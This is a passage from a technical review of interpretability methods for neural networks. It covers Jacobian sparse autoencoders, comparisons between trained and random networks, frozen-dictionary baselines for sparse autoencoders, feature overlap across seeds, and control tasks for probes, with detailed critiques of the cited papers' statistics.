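If raising input latent j by 0.1 raises output latent i by 0.04, then the slope J_ij is 0.4. When a slope is near zero, a small change in the input latent has almost no effect on the output latent. If most slopes are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person may be able to follow the computation.

Two ordinary autoencoders don't aim for this, because each learns only to reconstruct its own vectors. Farnik and colleagues therefore added the size of the slopes to the loss:

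loss = error on x + error on y + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose two output latents have slopes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) with respect to two input latents, so each output depends on both inputs. If the second autoencoder rotates its two output directions by 45 degrees and flips one of them, the slopes can become (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). The sum of the squares stays at 1, but the sum of the absolute values falls from 2 to about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the version in which each output depends on one input.

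Calculating the slopes looks impossible at first. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full table has about a trillion entries. But only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² slopes per token can be nonzero, which is 1,024 for k = 32. For these, Farnik and colleagues derived a formula:

J = (E W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ D)

The columns of D are the directions of the active input latents. W₁ maps them to the MLP's hidden neurons, and φ′(z) is the slope of each neuron's response. W₂ maps the neurons to the output, and the rows of E are the encoder weights of the active output latents. Training a pair this way takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

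With a moderate penalty, the Jacobian became much sparser and the reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents' auto-interpretability scores, the usual measure, stayed about the same as those of ordinary autoencoders.

### The Jacobian in trained and random networks

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia models with reinitialized weights. They measured sparsity as the share of the k² possible slopes whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens. The trained networks had a substantially smaller share of large slopes than the reinitialized ones at layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model and layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter model.

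The gap also appeared with ordinary autoencoders, but it was modest. Adding the Jacobian penalty made the slopes sparser, with a much larger relative improvement for the trained network than for the random one. If the penalty could make any MLP's Jacobian sparse, the random network should have improved as much. Farnik and colleagues conclude that training gives the MLP a sparse computational structure, though they call the finding preliminary.

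The scale of the slopes is a possible confound. If every slope in the random network were twice as large as in the trained one, more of them would exceed 0.01 even if the pattern were no denser. To address the same problem when comparing their method with ordinary autoencoders, Farnik and colleagues calculated several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mostly on a few large slopes. They found that the penalty made the Jacobian sparser and only slightly smaller overall. That check doesn't cover the comparison between trained and random networks, where reinitialization could change the size of the slopes. Rescaling each Jacobian to the same overall size before counting the slopes above 0.01 would help.

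A slope might be accurate only for small changes, so the researchers also lowered input latents by 1, a large change given their median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the slope closely predicted the change in the output latent. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of input and output latents, 88% had a linear relationship, and most of the rest had one that was flat up to a threshold and linear above it.

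A gap in Jacobian sparsity between trained and random networks is evidence that training organized the MLP, but a researcher still has to find out what any given connection does. The connection may be simple. For example, one of the strongest in the 410-million-parameter model links an input latent and an output latent that both fire on "didn", "isn" and "couldn", just before the "'t", so it describes the processing of word fragments.

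### Transcoders and crosscoders

Nobody appears to have published a random-weight control for transcoders or crosscoders. A transcoder is a wide replacement for an MLP that learns to produce the same output from the same input while keeping only a few hidden units active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared 50 randomly chosen transcoder latents with 50 autoencoder latents from the same layer of a trained Pythia model. Raters who didn't know which set each latent came from found about as many interpretable latents in both. That supports transcoders as an alternative to autoencoders, but both kinds of latent could be interpretable because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

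A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP's computation, and it can do this even when the MLP is random. For the word "vegetables", it could learn one latent that detects the word and outputs whatever arbitrary vector the random MLP produces. So neither accurate imitation nor a readable latent would show that the MLP had learned anything. It might be more useful to compare how many latents a transcoder needs to imitate the trained MLP and the random one to the same accuracy.

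A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two or more networks, with a separate decoder for each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes using one to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version. Each latent has a ratio that is near 1 if the latent belongs to the base model alone and near 0.5 if both models share it. Two random networks that read the same text would probably share many single-token latents, so a shared latent may not be a concept that both networks learned.

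The nearest published control is in *SharedSAE* (2026), which trained one dictionary across four language models. At a given token, the four models agreed on between 52 and 60 of the 128 selected latents. To estimate chance agreement, *SharedSAE* shuffled the latents 100 times among others of similar frequency, and the agreement fell to about 3. How often latents fire clearly doesn't explain the match. But shuffling also breaks any link between latents and particular words, so this control can't distinguish a shared learned concept from a shared response to a word such as "vegetables". Applying the same shared-dictionary method to four random networks could distinguish the two.

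### Which measures work, and why

The measures that showed large gaps between trained and random networks compared latents with facts from outside the network or examined the network's own computation. Neither property guarantees a gap. Amino acid types are external facts with perfectly reliable labels, but hundreds of latents in the shuffled protein model matched them. With the same network, autoencoders and F1 method, no latents matched binding sites, because a binding site depends on its surroundings and an amino acid type is just the token itself.

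Token distribution entropy separated the larger Pythia models from their random versions, even though it uses no external labels and doesn't examine how the network computes anything. It works because it measures how widely a latent's activations spread across different tokens.

A measure of what latents represent can separate trained networks from random ones if the current token couldn't supply the answer, as with board positions, binding sites and broad token distributions. A measure of computation can do so if a random network wouldn't have the measured property by default. Success at imitating an MLP doesn't separate them, because any MLP maps inputs to outputs. But there's no reason to expect a random MLP's slopes to line up with a sparse set of latents.

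Auto-interpretability scores complicate this rule, because they sometimes separate the networks too. Heap and colleagues report that the random versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model scored relatively low and that the gap narrowed in larger models. They also cite Bricken's one-layer network as a case where the scores distinguished trained weights from random ones, although the median score was higher for the shuffled weights. The gap may be wider in the smallest Pythia model because tokens have to share latents in its dictionary. A trained network can then group related words, which are easy to describe together, while a random network has no basis for doing so. A researcher who tested the score only on the smallest model could reasonably conclude that it detects learning, but that conclusion would be wrong for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

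## Randomizing the dictionary: trained autoencoders against frozen random ones

Replacing a network's weights with random ones tests whether the network's training mattered. A researcher can test the autoencoder's training in the same way, by keeping the trained network and freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, released in February 2026 and later revised. The ICML 2026 website lists the revised version.

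### A synthetic test with known features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data for which they did have one. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each sample by adding up a few of them:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active in each sample. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the typical number active. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

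In one version of the data, every feature appeared in one of every 160 samples. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in language models.

The revised paper tests TopK and three other architectures. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together.

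With uneven frequencies, BatchTopK recovered 297 of the 3,200 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), although both explained 71% of the variance. Matryoshka did about as badly, but TopK recovered 43%. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 3, despite explaining 67% of the variance.

In the uneven data, the recovered features were almost all common ones, which is largely why the autoencoder could explain 71% of the variance while recovering only 9% of the features. The distribution of frequencies implies that the 297 most common features produce roughly 60% of the variance (a figure the paper doesn't give), so an autoencoder that captured only those would explain about that much.

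That explanation doesn't work for the equal-frequency data, where no feature is more common than another. BatchTopK and JumpReLU must have found other directions that reconstruct the samples fairly well. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that good reconstruction doesn't require finding the true features.

TopK's near-perfect result on the same samples shows that the features could be recovered. The failure was therefore due to particular architectures and how they were trained, rather than to sparse autoencoders in general. Korznikov and colleagues give TopK's success little weight because, on a real language model, its frozen versions came as close to the trained one as the other architectures' frozen versions did to theirs.

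The artificial features also occur independently of each other, unlike those in text. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder, and they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. It measures recovery by the mean over all features of the best cosine that any latent reaches:

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
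|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The paper takes these numbers as confirmation, since three architectures have high explained variance but poor recovery. But the two measures rank the architectures in the same order at k = 20 and in nearly the same order at k = 100. On this benchmark, explained variance is therefore a decent guide to which autoencoder has found more features, even though it overstates how many each has found.

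### Three ways to handicap an autoencoder

For real language models, where recovery can't be measured directly, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three frozen baselines:

| Baseline | Decoder directions | Encoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Random and fixed | Trained |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained, but each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | Trained |
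| Frozen encoder | Trained | Random and fixed |

The frozen decoder tests whether it matters what the latents add to the reconstruction. The frozen encoder tests whether it matters which contexts activate them, though it still learns its thresholds. The reasoning is that the learned directions and activation patterns are the decomposition, so an autoencoder that has learned a meaningful one should clearly outperform the frozen versions, which couldn't learn it.

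Most of the experiments used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, and each was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Within a comparison, all versions had the same starting weights, data order and training settings.

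They tried random directions drawn uniformly and random directions drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, which favours the dimensions the network uses most. For a BatchTopK autoencoder, matching the covariance raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 when the decoder was frozen, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 when the encoder was frozen. The main results use whichever kind worked better for each baseline, which is the matched kind for the frozen decoder and the uniform kind for the others. A frozen decoder with matched covariance therefore contains some information about the trained network, since its directions reflect the covariance of the network's activations.

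The language model here is fully trained, unlike the random transformers of Heap and colleagues, so a readable latent in a frozen autoencoder may well reflect what the network learned. If the network places similar contexts near each other, even a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related contexts. If trained and frozen autoencoders score equally well, training the autoencoder added little that the score can detect.

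### Descriptions, probes and edits

Korznikov and colleagues compared the autoencoders on explained variance and three other scores. The auto-interpretability score is accuracy on the detection task of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, with a narrower set of examples. GPT-4o mini described each of 200 random latents from at most 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, and the test used 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent. The researchers left out latents that almost never fired, which made up at most 1% of any dictionary.

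Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept. To detect whether a news article is about sport, for example, one computes each latent's mean activation on sports articles and on other articles, and picks the latent with the largest difference. One then trains a simple classifier to predict the topic from that latent alone, or from the top five. If the autoencoder has a latent for sport, one latent should be enough to predict the topic well. The tests covered people's professions, product categories and sentiment, the language of a text, programming languages and news topics. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

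A high probing score shows a concept is easy to find among the latents but doesn't show that an autoencoder was the best way to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports several uses of probing where autoencoders looked promising at first but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results.

RAVEL tests causal editing by trying to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the others. It encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder. It then learns a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, copies them, and decodes the result back into the network. After a successful edit, the network completes text as if Paris were in Japan but its people still spoke French. The score averages "cause" (how often the targeted attribute changes) and "isolation" (how often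 the other attributes stay the same).

An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. A RAVEL score near 0.5 is therefore no evidence of useful editing.

### Do the baselines match?

The abstract claims that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" and gives three comparisons: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The detailed results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, are less uniform. The values are means and standard deviations over three random seeds:

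| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BatchTopK** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
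| **JumpReLU** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.843 ± 0.027 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 ± 0.000 | 0.672 ± 0.036 | 0.735 ± 0.036 | 0.739 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 ± 0.003 | 0.694 ± 0.015 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.551 ± 0.030 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 ± 0.003 | 0.635 ± 0.010 | 0.747 ± 0.012 | 0.623 ± 0.024 |

No single baseline achieves all three headline figures. The editing and interpretability figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing figure of 0.69 matches the frozen decoder's score. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.66 on probing with one latent. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, not far above the score for an edit that does nothing.

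The strictly frozen baselines also reconstruct the activations much less accurately. The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the soft-frozen decoder, 43% for the frozen decoder and 52% for the frozen encoder. The soft-frozen decoder explains about as much variance as a fully trained autoencoder of the older ReLU type.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar control on image models and finds the same kind of gap. In one setting, the trained autoencoders left 10.5% of the variance unexplained with an average of 552 active latents. Autoencoders with random decoders left 18.5% unexplained, even though they had 1,177 active.

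The soft-frozen decoder scored almost as high on interpretability as the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder, with a mean of 0.88 against 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues give examples of readable latents in their baselines, such as one for words expressing kindness and another for measurements and quantities. But they chose these from the best-scoring of the 200 latents, so the examples don't show that readable latents are typical.

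A probing score depends only on the latents' activations, which the encoder determines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore leaves autoencoders with scrambled decoders out of its sparse-probing tests, because they would score the same as the originals. The auto-interpretability score also uses only the activations. An autoencoder with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so it is a weak null model for both scores.

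The frozen encoder is the fairer test. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.64, lower than the trained autoencoder's 0.72 but still well above chance. In an experiment by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, an autoencoder left at its random starting weights scored barely above chance. Training seems to affect which contexts activate a latent a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen baselines' probing scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. For example, in 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.09. Using the labels to pick the best latent therefore makes a random dictionary score higher than its typical latent would.

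### Which differences are statistically significant

The revised paper adds a significance test for every comparison between a trained autoencoder and a frozen one. For each measure, the tests cover five frozen versions (the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, each with both kinds of random direction, plus the soft-frozen decoder) across two architectures and three sets of activations, which gives 30 comparisons. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on causal editing.

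That leaves 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, nearly a third, without a significant difference. (The paper says about a quarter.) A test with three seeds per group can easily miss a real difference, so a nonsignificant result is not evidence that the two are equal. For example, the frozen decoder trails the trained BatchTopK autoencoder on probing by 0.029, but the trained scores alone have a standard deviation of 0.026. In a closer JumpReLU comparison, a frozen decoder with uniform random directions scored 0.702 against 0.704 for the trained autoencoder.

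On causal editing, the trained autoencoder significantly beat a strictly frozen encoder or decoder in 20 of 24 comparisons. It won none of the six comparisons with the soft-frozen decoder. One of the strictly frozen baselines, a JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B, had also collapsed. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, so beating it proves very little.

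Many of the editing tests left almost no room for a difference between trained and frozen autoencoders, because all of them scored close to what an edit that does nothing would score. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 on RAVEL and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.53. Only at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B did the trained autoencoders score clearly above the do-nothing level, and there the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions scored well below them. The near-ties elsewhere show mainly that the editing task was too hard for any of the autoencoders.

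Probing with five latents gives the trained autoencoders a larger advantage. The best frozen baseline was between 3% and 8% worse, and the soft-frozen decoder in the layer 12 experiment dropped from 0.85 to 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues used this test to address the objection that an autoencoder may represent a concept through a group of latents even if no single latent matches it. They consider the gaps too small to support that idea, and add that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time. But the soft-frozen decoder's drop of 0.13 is about twice its drop on the one-latent test, which if anything favours the view that training organizes groups of latents.

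### How far a soft-frozen latent can turn

The soft-frozen decoder provides the strongest evidence for the paper's thesis, so a lot depends on how random it really is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its latents are very unlikely to match any true feature. A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start can only point somewhere within a cap around that start, about 37 degrees in every direction. The probability that a given feature lies inside a random cap is at most

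exp(−nτ²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions and τ is the minimum cosine. With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, that is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. Multiplying by the 73,728 latents gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶ on the chance that any of them can point exactly at the feature. The paper concludes that the soft-frozen decoder must work by combining nearly random directions efficiently.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out latents that point exactly at a feature. A latent can come quite close without leaving its cap, as a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows. Let s be the latent's starting direction and f a true feature. In so many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so treat s and f as exactly perpendicular. The latent can then turn to

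d = 0.8 s + 0.6 f

This vector has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, which the constraint allows. Its cosine with f is 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions. By the paper's formula, the chance that a random direction comes that close to a given feature is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Several such latents together can match a feature more closely than one can alone. If four latents with unrelated starting directions all turn toward the same feature in this way and fire equally strongly together, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with it, because the feature's part adds up while the random parts partly cancel. However, a token with 160 active latents could represent only 40 features this way. This calculation shows what the constraint permits, but whether real soft-frozen latents behave this way is an empirical question.

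A soft-frozen latent would still fail the synthetic test, which requires a cosine of 0.8 with a true feature. To reach that, it would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28, and the best of 73,728 random starts has only about 0.09. So the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly doesn't contain the true features. But training can move its latents much closer to them, so it's better described as a partly trained dictionary than as a random one.

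Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter constraints on BatchTopK. The table puts their results between those for a completely frozen decoder with uniform random directions and those for a fully trained one. The second column is calculated in the same way as the 0.6 above:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
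|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The paper emphasizes the rows from 0.80 to 0.95, where reconstruction gets worse as the constraint tightens but probing and editing hardly change. However, letting each direction turn by at most 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) closes more than three fifths of the gap in explained variance between a frozen and a trained decoder, and most of the gap in editing. This suggests that much of the useful learning happens through small turns, so a decoder that is still close to its start may have learned a good deal.

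### The lazy-training hypothesis

The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU autoencoder without constraints, its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most decoder vectors still pointed in nearly their initial directions. After 10% of the steps, explained variance was 0.82 and most decoder vectors still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their initial directions.

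They proposed that autoencoders train lazily. In lazy training, a neural network's loss falls a great deal while its weights barely change. An autoencoder trained this way would improve its reconstruction by slightly adjusting its random latents, without discovering new directions. If that's right, the latents researchers label depend a lot on the random initialization.

The soft-frozen results are consistent with this but don't confirm it. They show that good reconstruction doesn't require large movements, but unconstrained autoencoders may still make them. The cosines come from the first tenth of training, and a cosine of 0.8 isn't a tiny adjustment, as the calculation above shows. The revised paper hypothesizes that the encoder mostly learns to select useful combinations from a rich random dictionary, and states that this mechanism is unconfirmed.

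### What the revision changed

The conclusion also narrowed in other ways. The first version's abstract suggested that sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract concludes that current metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and the revised paper describes itself as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The first version reported that sparse autoencoders failed the synthetic test, while the revised version reports that three of the four architectures failed it.

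The evidence supports the revised conclusion about the metrics much better than the original one about the method. If a half-trained dictionary scores as well as a fully trained one, the score can't show that full training found the true features. But a tie can also mean that the test is too easy, too noisy or too insensitive, and RAVEL is too insensitive away from layer 12. The claim that the baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries remains in the revised abstract, although the new significance tests contradict it for explained variance and for most of the probing and editing comparisons.

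The revision also recommends that anyone who proposes a new kind of autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data, evaluate them with the same metrics, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each metric separately. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so the extra compute is modest for a model of this size. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that if an architecture clearly beat the baselines, that would be stronger evidence of real feature learning.

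They have not run the baselines on transcoders or crosscoders and don't assume that the gaps would be the same there. They also visually compared publicly available autoencoders with random-weight versions on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. At layers 3 and 9, some latents of the trained autoencoders responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did. At layers 5 and 7, many trained latents were ambiguous, so the difference wasn't always clear. Other researchers, including Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, have since cited the paper as a warning about reconstruction.

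### Whether latents recur across training runs

Another way to test how much a dictionary depends on its random initialization is to train a second autoencoder that differs only in the random seed. The two dictionaries should share most of their features if autoencoders find the network's real ones, and few if the latents are largely products of the initialization.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on the sixth MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using 8 billion tokens of text. Each autoencoder received the same data in the same order.

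The latents of two autoencoders come in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

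By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared between two seeds. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in any one had no partner in the other eight.

Under this test's null model, two sets of random directions would share practically nothing. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 times the typical value for unrelated directions. The 30% to 42% overlap is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of latents come from the activations and not from the random start. The test provides no such evidence for the remaining latents.

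The shared latents also limit how far the lazy-training hypothesis can apply. If two latents with unrelated starts both turn toward the same feature as far as the soft-frozen constraint allows, each has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the other latent, far below the 0.7 needed for a match. Latents that match across seeds have therefore very probably moved further than the constraint allows. This evidence comes from a different model and 16 times as much training data as the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, so lazy training may still describe shorter runs or the latents without a match.

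Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones did. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used ReLU autoencoders with fewer latents. Another study matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2, but this worked because those autoencoders had all started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that trained them.

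How easily a latent can be described doesn't reliably predict whether it will recur in another autoencoder. Latents shared by more seeds had higher auto-interpretability scores on average, but many that appeared in only one autoencoder were also easy to describe. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on fragments inside longer, often non-English words.

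Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same matching procedure to study the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. One of their test cases was the same layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Architecture | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Shared (both cosines above 0.7) |
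|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The benchmark scores changed much less than the latents did, so two dictionaries can share only a small fraction of their latents and still score nearly the same. The smaller runs were already close to the reference on reconstruction, and more data didn't consistently help on several other measures. One ReLU autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL, while its reference, trained on 100 times as much data, scored 0.641. Korznikov and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they froze parts of the autoencoder.

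Agreement between the two pairings is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small autoencoder's latent fired on medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, the two latents had practically the same description, comparative words such as those followed by "than".

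These runs were designed to vary the amount of data, not the seed, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those of Paulo and Belrose. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, part of the agreement may come from the shared starting weights, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

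Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the amount of data grows, two runs converge to the same latents, apart from their order, if they share the same objective, the data represent that objective well, training reaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features. The last condition is the doubtful one, because several different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well, and then more data can't make training prefer one of them. Korznikov and colleagues cite the same difficulty from older dictionary learning theory, in which recovering a unique dictionary can be impossible under weak assumptions and computationally infeasible in general.

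Two dictionaries can share structure even when their individual latents don't match. Ghosh and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. In two dimensions, one run might use the horizontal and vertical axes and another the two diagonals. No latent in one run would then have a cosine above 0.71 with a latent in the other, yet both runs would describe the same plane. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a practically useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

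## Shuffling labels, tasks and data: controls for probes and dictionaries

A randomization check can also leave the trained network and the method unchanged and scramble the labels or the activations. Probes need this kind of check because researchers train them on labelled examples of the property they are meant to detect. A probe for nouns gets thousands of examples of nouns, while a sparse autoencoder must learn a latent for nouns without labels.

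Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a network's activations with 97% accuracy. The network may have learned about parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorizes that the embedding of "walk" goes with the label "verb". Such a probe needs only the word's identity from the network.

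The input alone can also be enough to predict the label. Counting words such as "goal" and "coach" is often enough to tell whether an article is about sport, and the activations of an untrained network also encode which words the article contains. A probe for sport could therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize by training it on labels that the network cannot have learned. Their control task has the same inputs and possible labels as the real task, but each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one random label for all its occurrences.

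In "dogs run" the word "run" is a verb, and in "a long run" it is a noun. For the control task, the random draw might make "run" a preposition and "dogs" a determiner. Then "run" counts as a preposition in both phrases, in the training text and in the test text. To do well, a probe has to recognize the word and remember its arbitrary label. Selectivity measures how much better it does on the real task:

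selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with 45 part-of-speech tags, and drew the random labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs. These are the results for ELMo's first LSTM layer, in percent:

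| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, where the labels are arbitrary. Its selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 may even overstate how selective it is. A probe can often predict the part of speech of a new word from its context, but it can't predict a random label it has never seen. If 4% of the test words were new, a perfect memorizer would lose nearly 4 points on the control task for that reason alone.

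The MLP's mistakes also suggest that it partly computed the tags itself. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and then combined them.

Making the MLP smaller or training it on fewer sentences raised its selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise their selectivity.

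Hewitt and Liang also built a control for grammatical dependencies, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last one. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 and 82.4, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives this selectivity as 16.7, which its table lists for a version with dropout.) The MLPs were still the most accurate on this task after tuning for selectivity, so ELMo may hold some syntactic information in a form that a bilinear probe can't read.

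### Why selectivity isn't evidence of learning

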